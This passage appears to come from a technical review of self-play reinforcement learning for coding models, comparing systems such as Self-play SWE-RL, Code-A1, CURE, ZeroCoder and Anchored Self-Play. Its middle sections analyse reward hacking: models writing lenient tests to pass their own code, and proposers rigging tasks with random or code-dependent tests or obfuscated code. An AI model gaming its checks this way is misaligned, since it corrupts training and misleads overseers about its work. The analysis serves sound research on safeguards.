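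The test doesn't separate these two explanations. A third version, with a frozen proposer that kept making new bugs, would show how much of the benefit comes from fresh tasks alone. Choi and colleagues include a frozen proposer in their comparison, though they work with short programs instead of whole projects. In Absolute Zero, the version that trained only the solver kept receiving new tasks and lost just 1.4 points.

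All three versions of the instructions for making bugs improved the model, but simply asking for bugs helped least. It tended to produce one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, much like the requested bugs that gave the lowest scores in SWE-smith. Telling the proposer to remove large pieces of code worked better, because the solver then had to understand the project well enough to rebuild them. Choosing at random between removing code and undoing past changes worked best.

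Rewarding the proposer for bugs of the right difficulty worked only slightly better than giving it +1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single, noisy solve rate gives the proposer too little information about what made a bug hard. Bugs that are too easy or too hard also waste attempts but do the solver little harm.

This result means that the carefully designed reward is probably not the main reason for the system's success, though difficulty may still matter. The proposer shares its parameters with the solver, so even with the simpler reward, its bugs change as the solver improves. Wei and colleagues think this may be enough to keep the tasks useful.

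### Results from other teams

Other attempts to use the method have produced smaller gains. In *SWE-growth*, Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 1.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, including 0.5 from a preliminary stage of training on recordings of Kimi K3. Two rounds of self-play added the other 0.9 points, less than the variation of about 1.3 points between repeated evaluations. The final score was nearly the same with eight attempts per task (29.2%) as with four (29.1%).

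This is weak evidence against the original result, because the training was much smaller. A closely related version with a teacher generated only about 100 million tokens in total. Xiao and colleagues' adaptation for Socratic-SWE, which used far more tasks, gained 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. Both teams implemented the method as a baseline for their own methods, so they may have put less effort into tuning it. Nobody has repeated the experiment at its original scale with another base model.

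### How much human data the method still needs

Wei and colleagues say that their system needs no human-labelled issues or test commands. This is accurate, but people still supply much of what the model learns from:

| | Programming puzzles | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | pretrained on human writing and code | pretrained on human writing and code | pretrained on human writing and code, then fine-tuned |
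| Starting material | 155 human-written puzzles | one trivial program | real projects with their software installed |
| What the model makes | puzzles and solutions | programs, inputs and descriptions | bugs, test scripts and weakened tests |
| What decides if an answer is right | the puzzle's own check | running the program | the project's existing tests |

The last row matters most for Self-play SWE-RL. The proposer chooses the tests and writes the script that runs them, but the test files must exist in the original project and the system restores them before grading, so the project's own tests define a correct repair. The original code also provides a known solution from the start. In both respects, the tasks resemble those in SWE-smith.

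The best way to make bugs depends on even more human work, because it uses old fixes from the project's history, each for a mistake that a programmer noticed.

The method removes the work of connecting these materials into tasks. It doesn't need a list of fail-to-pass tests, a parser for each testing program or a pull request with a linked issue. Dropping the linked issue greatly increases the number of possible tasks, because most pull requests with tests don't have one.

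Self-play SWE-RL doesn't remove the hardest step in mining, which is getting the software to run; Wei and colleagues used ready-made containers from the Code World Model project. The method also can't use projects with too few working tests, whereas CodeMidas can make tasks from source code alone. Self-play SWE-RL is best described as training without human-written task descriptions rather than without human data.

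### Whether self-play can add knowledge without outside material

Wei and colleagues consider real projects essential and doubt that systems like Absolute Zero can go far without them. They imagine a person who has nothing but a Python interpreter to learn from. With enough time, that person could master every detail of the language, but couldn't discover what programmers have learned by building real software, because most of it doesn't follow from the rules of Python.

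The page counter gives a small example of such knowledge. Running the function in Python shows what it returns for an empty list, but not whether the website should show zero pages or one, which depends on what users expect and how the rest of the site works. Go is different because its rules fully define winning, so a program can discover good play without outside information.

Wei and colleagues make a similar argument about language. Two copies of a model could learn to communicate efficiently in a way that no person understands, and nothing in their game would correct this. Models therefore need continued contact with human language to work with people, which is another reason Wei and colleagues limit self-play to technical skills.

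Liu and colleagues describe two problems with self-play that uses no outside material. If a model writes both the questions and the answers, its factual errors can build up as it trains on them. If the proposer knows nothing that the solver doesn't, it will struggle to keep setting useful challenges. In their system, SPICE, the proposer writes a question from a document, and the solver has to answer without seeing the document.

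With a model of 4 billion parameters, the documents raised the average score on mathematics and general reasoning from 40.7% to 43.9%. This comparison is better evidence of their effect than SPICE's lead over Absolute Zero (44.9% to 40.7% with the same base model), because SPICE also rewards its proposer differently. With the documents but Absolute Zero's reward, SPICE scored only 40.7%.

Accumulating errors are mainly a problem when nothing outside the model checks the answers. R-Zero, another self-play system from 2025, treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct. Liu and colleagues report that R-Zero began to get worse after three or four rounds, as the accuracy of these majority answers fell from 79% to 63%. *SPADE* (2026) reports that a related system that drew on a knowledge base kept improving after R-Zero had levelled off.

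Coding self-play avoids this problem by running the code, but it can still run out of useful tasks. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) lists Absolute Zero among the methods that improve quickly and then become unstable, because the proposer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks.

The argument is too strong if it means that a model can't learn anything new without outside material. AlphaZero learned strategies that nobody had to know beforehand, because they all followed from the rules of the game. In a more surprising example, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and Li, 2026) describes two randomly initialized models trained without human data. One wrote programs for a simple universal computer, and the other learned to predict their output. With more computing power, the second model steadily improved at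 predicting natural data, which neither model had trained on.

The models in that experiment had no prior knowledge, so computation alone can evidently teach general patterns that are useful elsewhere. It can't teach facts that depend on human choices, such as the name of a function in a particular library. Wei and colleagues' argument is convincing for such facts, which make up a large part of programming.

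Nobody has tested the argument directly for coding by comparing self-play in real projects with self-play in projects the model invented. The closest evidence is an experiment that Wei and colleagues report as a failure, in which they trained a model only on 23 projects from the two benchmarks, using versions older than any of the test problems. Although the model was trained and tested on the same projects, it did no better than a model trained on a larger number of unrelated ones. They think 23 projects offered too little variety. If so, real code helps mainly by exposing the model to many different problems, and training on the particular projects used in the test matters less.

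## Whether a model that writes its own tests will collude with itself

Self-play SWE-RL takes its tests from the project, so the model can choose which tests to run but can't write easier ones. Other self-play systems have one model write both the solutions and the tests. This removes the need for a well-tested project, but the model could collude with itself by writing lenient tests so that its own solutions earn rewards.

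Suppose a model writes the original faulty page counter, which gives three pages for 20 entries, and then tests it with this line:

```python
assert page_count(20, 10) > 0
```

If a model writes a page counter test that almost any wrong program would pass along with a correct one, that single test isn't evidence of collusion, because models often write weak tests through lack of skill. Evidence of collusion would be tests that become more lenient during training because leniency increases the reward.

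### Three similar failures

A model can also make the same mistake in its solution and its tests. Suppose the statement says that an empty list has zero pages, but the model overlooks this. It writes a solution that returns one page and a test that expects one. This differs from leniency because the test would reject a correct solution. The mistake can happen without any training, and two separate models could make it if they misread the statement in the same way.

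The damage depends on how often a solution and its test contain the same error. Suppose solutions and tests are each wrong 30% of the time, and each test accepts only one exact answer, so a correct solution passes only a correct test.

| How the errors are related | Solutions that earn the reward | Share of those that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and wrong tests never match wrong solutions | 49% | 0% |
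| Independent, but always the same error when both are wrong | 58% | 16% |
| Always occur together, and always the same error | 100% | 30% |

The average reward rises down the table as the grading gets worse, so a high reward during training isn't reassuring.

The other two failures involve a proposer that sets tasks for a solver. In a rigged task, the proposer gets its reward whatever the solver does, for example because the tests pass at random. A narrow proposer sets real tasks but relies on one trick, which it makes harder as the solver improves. Either way, the solver eventually stops learning anything useful.

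Running the tests on a known correct solution exposes the mistaken empty-list test but not the lenient page-counter test. To catch a lenient test, a developer has to run it on solutions known to be wrong.

### The argument that collusion will happen

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, state the case most directly. They argue that a single model that can see the code it is testing will write trivial tests, because the reward for passing code makes up for the penalty for weak testing. The argument has four premises:

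- The same weights produce the solutions and the tests.
- A lenient test raises the combined reward of the two roles.
- The test writer sees the code it is testing.
- Nothing outside the model decides whether a solution is correct.

A model can write lenient tests even if it doesn't share weights with the model being tested. Code-A1 uses two separate models, and in one trial Wang and colleagues rewarded the test writer only for producing valid tests. The test writer converged on trivial tests, even though it received none of the other model's reward.

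A model can also write lenient tests without seeing the code, since almost any solution passes a test as loose as `> 0`. But seeing the code lets it write lenient tests that are harder to detect. A model that can see the faulty page counter could test it with 21 entries and with seven, and avoid 20, which would expose the fault. Both tests would check for the exact correct answer, and the faulty code would pass.

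Checking the model's tests against a known correct solution doesn't always expose collusion. The solution can confirm that 21 entries need three pages, but it can't show that the tests leave out the case the code gets wrong. Trusted tests work better if they determine the reward for the code, because the model then can't raise that reward by writing lenient tests of its own.

### Whether training follows the combined reward

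The premise about combined rewards is easy to check for Self-play SWE-RL. For a bug that a share $s$ of the attempts repair, adding the proposer's reward to the solver's average reward gives

$$\left[1-(1+a)s\right] + (2s-1) = (1-a)s$$

With $a = 0.8$, the total is $0.2s$, which rises as bugs get easier. It is 0.025 for a bug that one attempt in eight repairs, 0.175 for one that seven in eight repair, and 0.2, the maximum, for one that every attempt repairs. So although the two roles have opposing incentives, a single agent maximizing the total would plant trivial bugs.

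Wei and colleagues don't add the proposer's and solver's rewards together, so the rest of this paragraph is inferred from their formulas. Training probably doesn't optimize their sum, because it makes each piece of text more or less likely according to that text's own reward. The proposer's reward applies to the text that made the bug, and the solver's to the text of the repair. When seven of eight attempts repair a bug, the solver does well, but the proposer gets a negative reward and becomes less likely to make similar bugs.

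Group-relative training also leaves the solver little to gain from an easy bug, because a bug that every attempt fixes gives no learning signal.

Because the two roles share weights, training the model to repair code can also change how it plants bugs. But there is no obvious reason for this side effect to make it plant easier bugs. A model that understood its own training might still try to maximize the total reward across both roles, but the proposer's reward would discourage that strategy.

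Wei and colleagues' trial of a flat +1 for any valid bug is indirect evidence that training does not follow the total reward. The total in that trial is $1 + (2s-1) = 2s$. As bugs get easier, it rises ten times as fast as the total under the original reward. If training followed the total, trivial bugs should have taken over and the scores should have suffered, but the model did almost as well. The evidence is indirect because the experiment compared benchmark scores, not how easy the bugs became.

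The risk of collusion is greater when a system gives solutions and tests the same reward. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this with a system called Sol-Ver, in which Llama 3.1 8B writes about 103,000 problems as well as their solutions and tests. If a solution passes all its tests, the system treats both as correct and fine-tunes the model on both. Solutions pass lenient tests more often, so this selection favours lenient tests even if the model has no strategy for colluding.

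### What Code-A1 shows

Code-A1 gives its two models opposing rewards. Both start from the same version of Qwen2.5-Coder. For each problem, the code model writes eight solutions. The test model sees each solution and writes eight sets of five tests for it. Each test consists of an input and the expected answer.

The system then runs the tests on a known correct solution. It discards tests that crash or repeat one another. If a test has the wrong expected answer, the system corrects it, but the error still lowers the test model's reward.

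In the simplest case, the code model's reward is $N$, the share of new tests its solution passes. The test model's reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-N)$$

where $V$ is the share of its tests that are valid. Once solutions have failed some tests on a problem, the system stores those tests in what Wang and colleagues call a Mistake Book. The code model must then pass the stored tests as well, and the test model earns more if its new tests are harder than the stored ones.

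Suppose all five tests are valid and the solution passes three. The code model gets 0.6 and the test model gets 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the test model had written five lenient tests instead, the code model would get 1.0 and the test model only 0.5. Lenient tests therefore lower the test model's reward but raise the total from 1.3 to 1.5. Wang and colleagues expect a single model to exploit this trade-off.

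They trained on 9,688 programming problems and compared Code-A1 with two other methods. One was self-play with a single model, and the other trained a code model on the tests supplied with the problems. The paper describes these tests as human-annotated, although they come from KodCode, which describes itself as a synthetic dataset. The table gives average scores on three benchmarks of short programming tasks.

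| Model size | Before training | Supplied tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3B | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7B | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Code-A1 leads at every size, but its advantage over self-play is only 0.3 points for the largest model.

These results don't show that collusion happens. Wang and colleagues assumed it would, so they didn't let the self-play model see the code it was testing. To support that assumption, they cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper that studied models tampering with their own rewards, not a model grading its own code.

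A further test with the 1.5-billion-parameter models makes the gap clear:

| | Test writer sees the code | Test writer doesn't see the code |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| One model | not tested | 55.9% |

With two models, hiding the code from the test writer lowered the average by two points, and the two models then did no better than one. Code-A1's advantage therefore seems to come from seeing the code. To find out whether this requires separate models, somebody would have to let a single model see its code while writing tests and measure whether the tests become lenient.

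Letting the test writer see the code can help it find faults that the supplied tests miss. In one of the paper's examples, a function must find every distinct set of three numbers that adds up to a target. A solution passed all the supplied tests but returned the same set more than once when the input contained repeated numbers. After training, the test model wrote inputs such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the fault.

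The self-play results also provide some evidence against collusion. The single model could still have raised its total reward by writing easy tests, since that doesn't require seeing the code. But its tests got stricter, judging by how many deliberately altered programs they caught on a separate benchmark:

| Model size | Before training | After self-play | After Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 22.3% | 28.9% | 26.4% |
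| 3B | 42.6% | 50.9% | 49.6% |
| 7B | 51.3% | 55.6% | 53.1% |

With five tests, the self-play model scored slightly higher than Code-A1's test model at every size, although a smaller share of its tests were correct. With only one test, the smallest self-play model caught fewer altered programs than it had before training. The results fit the idea that each role learns what its own reward favors.

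### Experiments that measure leniency

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement, using a system called CURE that was built by a different team from the one behind Code-A1. One model writes 16 solutions and 16 tests for each problem. The reward for the solutions depends only on trusted tests that come with the problem, so the model can't collude with itself in the usual sense.

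CURE rewards a test for telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Suppose six of the 16 solutions pass the trusted tests and ten fail. If a new test accepts all six correct solutions and rejects seven of the wrong ones, it earns +7. A test that accepts everything earns 0. A test that rejects any correct solution gets −1 for every wrong solution it accepts.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues tried a simpler reward, which gave a test 1 if every correct solution passed it and 0 otherwise. They then measured how often the tests accepted wrong solutions:

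| | Simple reward | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|
| A correct test accepts a wrong solution | 42.2% | 36.5% |
| A wrong test accepts a wrong solution | 14.7% | 9.1% |

The simple reward produced more lenient tests, as its design would suggest. The test writer was responding to its own badly designed reward rather than colluding, since leniency brought no extra reward for the solutions.

These figures also suggest that leniency does more harm than shared mistakes. In the earlier example, solutions and tests are each wrong 30% of the time, with independent errors. At the simple reward's rates, correct but lenient tests would let through wrong solutions in 8.9% of attempts (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.422), while wrong tests would do so in only 1.3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.147). The second figure is probably too low, because the model is more likely to get both the solution and the test wrong on harder problems.

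Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call the drift towards trivial tests "permissiveness collapse". Their system, CoVer, also uses trusted tests to reward the solutions. It rewards a new test according to how well its results distinguish better solutions from worse ones, so a test that every solution passes earns no reward.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, CoVer averaged 35.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 30.2% for the untrained model. Replacing its test reward with the simple one that CURE also tried lowered the average to 33.9%, and removing test writing altogether lowered it to 33.5%. The gap between those two scores is smaller than the 0.6-point difference between two runs of the full method, so it is within the noise. The simple reward therefore seems to have removed most of the benefit of learning to write tests, but it didn't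 make the model worse at writing code.

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the conditions for collusion because it can train without trusted tests. One model writes eight solutions and eight tests for each problem. The system runs every solution on every test, uses the results to select a group of solutions that seem correct, and rewards those solutions. It rewards a test if a randomly chosen solution from the group passes it.

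A test that always passes would satisfy this condition. ZeroCoder therefore also makes small changes to the selected solution and gives the test more reward for each altered version it rejects. Fan and colleagues measured how much this extra reward matters, using a version of the system that also had ten problems with trusted solutions and tests. The table gives average coding scores:

| Model size | Before training | Without the extra reward | With it |
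|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.0% | 19.2% | 21.1% |
| 4B | 30.4% | 33.3% | 35.8% |
| 7B | 34.7% | 35.3% | 42.2% |

For the largest model, almost all the improvement disappeared without the extra reward. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tests became trivial, which seems likely. But the remaining reward was for agreement with the selected solution, so a separate test model might also have learned to write trivial tests.

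Fan and colleagues also checked what share of the selected solutions failed the official tests. With fixed selection rules, this share fluctuated and sometimes rose during training, so more of the rewards went to wrong solutions. The share stayed lower when the system used the ten trusted problems to adjust its rule before each update. The researchers attribute the wrong rewards to fixed rules that didn't adapt as the model changed, but their measurement can't distinguish this cause from lenient tests or shared mistakes.

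Even so, training without any trusted problems raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 34.7% to as much as 39.8%, so imperfect self-grading can help, at least over the 150 updates in this experiment.

In all these cases, the reward for writing tests directly favoured lenient ones. Self-collusion requires a model to give up reward as a test writer to gain more as a solver, and none of the experiments shows this. In *Anchored Self-Play*, Choi and colleagues compare shared and separate weights, but for a model that breaks and repairs programs rather than one that writes tests.

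### Shared mistakes without any training

There is stronger evidence that a model's code and tests share mistakes than that the model colludes with itself. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that are "spuriously coupled" with wrong code. Its system doesn't train the model, so there is no reward to learn from, and the agreement between tests and code can't result from collusion.

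CoSPlay improves a set of solutions and a set of tests while the model works on a problem. It repeats four steps:

1. It replaces solutions that fail every test.
2. It rewrites the test that the fewest solutions pass, not counting tests that none pass.
3. It takes the test that the most solutions pass, not counting tests that all pass, and has the model repair the solutions that fail it.
4. It replaces tests that every solution passes or every solution fails.

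The second step targets shared mistakes. If only two of 16 solutions pass a test, those two may contain the same error as the test. The system shows the model the test and the solutions that passed it, and prompts it to write a new test that avoids the suspected error. However, the old test may have been correct but difficult, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is only a heuristic.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%, and the share of problems for which the system chose a correct solution rose from 22.1% to 33.2%.

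If several solutions tie for the most tests passed, CoSPlay runs them on new inputs and chooses from the largest group with matching outputs, because correct solutions all give the same output while wrong ones tend to differ. This fails when too many wrong solutions share a misunderstanding. Suppose five of 16 tied solutions are correct. CoSPlay chooses one of those five if the 11 wrong ones split into groups of four or fewer. But if six of the wrong ones treat an empty list as one page when the problem statement says zero, it chooses from those six instead.

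Sol-Ver uses a similar vote to choose a test's expected output. The model works out the output several times from the problem and the input, and the system keeps the most common result. This removes occasional mistakes, but if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, the system keeps the wrong output.

Training on majority votes can make a common mistake more common, because the winning answer earns the reward even when it is wrong. R-Zero's majority answers became less accurate over time, which fits this pattern.

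### Rigged tasks and narrow proposers

Opposed rewards discourage collusion, but they encourage a proposer to make tasks that the solver can't learn from. Wei and colleagues analyse this risk in their system, Self-play SWE-RL, where a sufficiently clever proposer could get its best possible reward while the solver learned nothing. Self-play in Go doesn't have this problem, because a player can't improve its results without playing better.

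The simplest way for the proposer to game its reward is to make the tests pass at random, with the probability that maximizes its expected reward, whatever the solver does. Most groups of solver attempts would still contain both passes and failures, so the tasks would look ideal by that measure, but the training signal would be noise.

Requiring the tests to be deterministic doesn't solve the problem, because the proposer could write tests that calculate the result from the exact text of the submitted code. Submissions would then pass or fail as if at random, though each would get the same result every time. If the original code must pass, the proposer could add an exception for it.

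Fixed tests don't completely solve the problem either. The proposer could put the random behaviour in the program itself, then make the whole codebase so hard to read that the solver couldn't find the cause. Wei and colleagues doubt that any rule could prevent every such trick while the proposer can write arbitrary code. But they present this kind of rigging as a theoretical possibility. Even a very capable model might not think of the strategy if it didn't know how its training worked.

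A proposer needs much less freedom to keep setting one kind of problem than to collude with the solver. Wei and colleagues use the example of long multiplication, where a proposer can keep adding digits until the solver usually fails. In software, it could keep making one type of bug harder to find, or combine several moderately hard jobs into one task. A solver that completes each job 80% of the time completes a task made of six independent jobs about 26% of the time. If it improves to 90% per job, the proposer can combine 13 jobs, which brings the solve rate back to about 25% and keeps the proposer's expected reward close to its maximum.

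Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on a large, varied collection of real code. They also recommend keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, so that it can learn to make valid bugs of roughly the right difficulty without learning to exploit the reward. This means limiting self-play, whereas in Go extensive self-play works well.

Their flat reward for valid bugs may be another safeguard. If every valid bug earns +1, a rigged task earns no more than an honest one, so rigging gains the proposer nothing. The proposer could still repeat one easy kind of valid bug, so the system would still need varied instructions and projects.

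### Comparing the safeguards

The main difference between these systems is what each one uses, apart from the model's own judgement, to decide what is correct.

| System | Outside standard | Protection against lenient tests | Protection against shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol-Ver | none | chooses tests that run more of the code and expect varied outputs | majority vote |
| ZeroCoder | none, or ten trusted problems | rewards tests that reject altered programs | agreement among solutions and tests |
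| CoSPlay | none | replaces tests that every solution passes | rewrites suspicious tests and compares outputs |
| CURE and CoVer | trusted tests for every problem | reward tests that separate better solutions from worse ones | trusted tests |
| Code-A1 | a known solution for every problem | rewards tests that the code fails | known solution corrects the expected answers |
| Self-play SWE-RL | the project's existing tests | restores the original test files before grading | existing tests |

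Code-A1 needs both of its protections, the known solution and the reward for making code fail. The known solution doesn't discourage easy tests, and the reward would encourage impossible tests if nothing checked the answers.

A formal verifier is a stricter outside standard. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), the model writes a specification, which is a precise logical statement of what a program must do. It then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The verifier, which is separate software, accepts the program only if the proof is valid. A valid proof covers every possible input, which tests can't do. But the specification can still be too weak. The faulty page counter, for example, would meet a specification that required only that a page count never be negative.

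Trusted tests give strong protection against collusion, but they are scarce, which is why developers turned to self-written tests. One compromise is to train the test writer on problems that have trusted tests and then use it on problems that don't. CURE tried this by using a trained 4-billion-parameter model to write the tests for training a separate 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. A frozen test writer can't become more lenient during this training, but the model it grades could still learn to exploit the cases its tests miss.

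## How the choice of tasks shapes what the model learns

A task can have sound tests and the right difficulty and still be nothing like a programmer's work. Suppose a proposer changes the repaired page counter to this:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    pages = (items + per_page - 1) // per_page
    return pages - (pages % 7 == 0)
```

The last line of a page-counting function subtracts a comparison that is true when the correct page count is a multiple of seven. Python treats true as 1, so the function returns one page too few in those cases. For example, a list of 65 entries at ten per page needs seven pages, but the function returns six. This bug is valid if the library has a test for such a list, and it also gives a strong learning signal if the solver fixes it in half its attempts. But nobody trying to count pages would write that line.

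A model can repair bugs like this by finding and deleting code that serves no purpose. That doesn't work on the original faulty counter, `items // per_page + 1`, because the programmer had a reason for every part of the line but overlooked lists that exactly fill their last page.

Realism is how closely the code, bugs and wording of tasks resemble those programmers meet at work. Diversity is how much the tasks in a collection vary, for example in type of bug, project, language and kind of work. A collection can have either without the other. For example, a thousand real off-by-one errors are realistic, but they are all the same type of bug.

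There is no standard measure of realism. In the SWE-at-Scale comparison by Chen and colleagues, engineers judged bugs from a model's failed rewrites more likely than real bugs to turn up at work in up to 51.8% of cases. They favoured bugs made on request over real ones much less often. Requested bugs also gave the lowest scores in SWE-smith's training comparison, so more realistic bugs may be better for training, although the requested bugs' lack of variety could also explain those scores.

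### The same programs with bugs from four sources

Choi and colleagues built a benchmark, BugSourceBench, to measure how much the origin of a bug matters. It uses short Python problems from an existing benchmark, BigCodeBench, each with a description, tests and a correct program. For every problem there are four faulty programs, and nothing else varies:

- In the human version, an annotator made one to four small edits to the correct program.
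- In the human-edited version, GPT-5 mini tried to solve the problem and failed, and an annotator then changed its program but left it wrong.
- In the other two versions, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b tried to solve the problem and failed.

Every faulty program runs and fails at least one test. One problem requires a function that adds up the rows of a table, performs a standard statistical analysis on the sums and plots how much of the variation the first component explains. The human annotator changed the number of components from one to ten, and the human-edited program plots the variance itself instead of the proportion. Both models added up the columns instead of the rows.

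The sources also differ in difficulty. Given the test output, Claude Sonnet repaired 81.1% of the human bugs but only 44.9% of Qwen's. This is probably because a human bug leaves most of a correct program in place, while a failed solution from Qwen may rest on a misunderstanding of the whole problem.

The annotators planted the human bugs on purpose, so the only accidental bugs in the benchmark are the ones the models made. A low score on the human bugs therefore shows weakness on small, deliberate edits by a few annotators, but it doesn't establish weakness on the bugs in real software.

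### How plain self-play drifted

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct as both proposer and solver on 900 other problems. The proposer edited a correct program to make four bugs. The solver made four attempts to repair each valid bug and could see the failing test output. The proposer received +1 for a bug if one, two or three attempts succeeded, −0.2 if none or all did, and −1 if the bug was invalid. The reward did not depend on whether the bug resembled one that a person would write.

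Both models improved at what they were trained to do. Later versions of the proposer made bugs that a frozen solver repaired less often, and later versions of the solver repaired more bugs from a frozen proposer. But the score on BugSourceBench rose early in training and then fell, most of all on the human and human-edited bugs. The proposer had moved towards hard but unrealistic bugs and the solver had adapted to them, which Choi and colleagues call distribution drift.

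Most of this decline does not show in the final scores, because the team used separate validation problems to choose which saved version of each model to report. The table shows the share of bugs each model repaired in one attempt, on 127 problems with four bugs each.

| Source of the bug | Before training | Frozen proposer | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.3% | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
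| Human-edited | 30.8% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 25.8% | 27.9% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The reported self-play model still repairs more human bugs than the untrained one. The drift was a fall from an earlier peak, so a developer could limit it by testing on a few realistic validation problems and stopping training in time. A second base model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, gained less from self-play. Its score on human bugs fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, a difference of about one problem.

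The frozen-proposer column gives results for a run that trained only the solver, on bugs from the untrained model. Self-play scored 1.2 points higher, but this difference doesn't cleanly measure what training the proposer adds, because the frozen-proposer run also included example bugs from the benchmark's four sources and plain self-play did not.

### Anchoring the proposer to example bugs

The last column shows the team's remedy, Anchored Self-Play. It starts with 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from the four sources and only from problems outside the test set. The method uses these bugs in two ways.

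The simpler method is to replace some of the proposer's bugs with reference bugs when training the solver. These turns don't update the proposer, because it didn't write the bug. When Choi and colleagues updated it on them anyway, the average score fell from 36.1% to 33.6%.

The other device changes the proposer's reward. A separate model turns each bug's edit into a list of numbers, in such a way that similar edits get similar lists. The system compares a new bug with its five nearest neighbours in the reference pool and converts the result into a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1. A valid bug then earns

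$$r = r_{\text{base}} + 0.2\,(s - \bar{s})$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ is the reward for difficulty and $\bar{s}$ is a running average of recent similarities. The system also caps the size of the term in brackets.

Group-relative training magnifies this small bonus, so bugs that are otherwise equally good can receive very different advantages depending on their similarity to the reference bugs. Suppose all four bugs for a problem have the right difficulty, and their similarities are 0.10 and 0.05 above the average and 0.05 and 0.10 below it. Their rewards are 1.02, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.98. The standard deviation is only 0.0158, so the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Without the bonus, all four rewards would be 1 and the proposer would learn nothing from these bugs.

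After this training, the proposer's bugs were closer to those in the reference pool and seemed to involve more of the program's logic. For a function that draws one chart for each name in a list, the untrained model introduced a simple bug, while the trained proposer removed the check for repeated names and made the function mishandle an error and return the wrong value.

The two changes helped much more together than separately. Adding reference bugs to the solver's training raised the self-play average from 29.1% to 29.5%, or about two more repairs out of 508. The similarity reward alone raised it to 30.9%. Using both raised it to 36.1%, or about 36 more repairs. Choi and colleagues explain that the similarity reward keeps the proposer's bugs realistic, while the reference bugs keep the solver training on realistic ones. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why each change helps so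 little without the other.

About three-quarters of the gain over plain self-play came from the two sets of model-made bugs. On human-made bugs, where the drift had been worst, the gain was only 1.3 points, or fewer than two problems.

#### Which reference bugs the pool contains

Choi and colleagues also varied what went into the pool:

| Reference bugs | Human | Human-edited | Qwen | gpt-oss | Average |
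|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain self-play) | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| Human only | 67.5% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% | 32.0% |
| Model-made only | 65.4% | 41.7% | 13.4% | 17.3% | 34.4% |
| All four sources | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

Each average here is calculated from the four scores in its row. The paper swaps the averages of the two middle rows, apparently by mistake.

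The choice of examples affects which bugs the model learns to repair. Human examples gave the best score on human bugs. On bugs from gpt-oss they gave the worst score, slightly below plain self-play. Model-made examples helped more with model-made bugs. They also gave the best score on human-edited bugs, which makes sense because those bugs began as a model's mistakes.

A varied set of examples may also help, apart from how well the examples match the target. On Qwen's bugs, the mixed pool beat the model-made pool by 7.9 points, or ten problems. The pool doesn't need to be large, since as few as 50 reference bugs improved on plain self-play.

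#### How far the gain carries over

The reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test, so the anchored model was trained on examples of what the benchmark measures. Those examples alone aren't enough to produce the gain, since fine-tuning directly on them lowered the average to about 21.5%, below the untrained model's.

The anchored model's advantage is smaller on other bugs. On DebugBench, a separate set of 1,340 faulty Python programs, it repaired 60.3%, the plain self-play model 58.7% and the untrained model 55.0%. Its lead over self-play was 1.6 points, compared with 7.0 on BugSourceBench. Training and testing on separate parts of DebugBench increased the lead to 7.6 points. Anchoring seems to work best when the developer already has examples of the bugs the model will face.

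Using one model for both roles doesn't seem to cause the drift. Plain self-play averaged 19.6% with separate models and 20.9% with a shared model, while anchored self-play averaged 34.8% and 35.5%, respectively. Choi and colleagues reasonably conclude that a reward based only on tests causes the drift. However, the 20.9% is well below the 29.1% in the main results for what appears to be the same method, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

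These experiments used single Python functions and supplied the test output, so the solver never had to find a fault among many files, deal with dependencies or work through a long series of commands. Nobody has shown the same drift in whole projects. Self-play SWE-RL kept its lead on benchmarks of real issues throughout its training run, although it restricts the proposer to removing code and undoing past changes. Restricting the proposer doesn't always help. When Choi and colleagues limited theirs to rule-based edits, the average was about 23.4%, again below the untrained model's.

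### Skills, habits and graders

A solver's reward on generated tasks can rise for several reasons. If the tasks are bugs in the pagination library, the solver might learn to check what happens when a list exactly fills its last page, a skill that is useful in any program with similar boundaries. It might instead learn to delete subtractions that serve no purpose, which works only because the proposer tends to add them. Or it might learn to satisfy the grader by working out what the tests check and doing only that.

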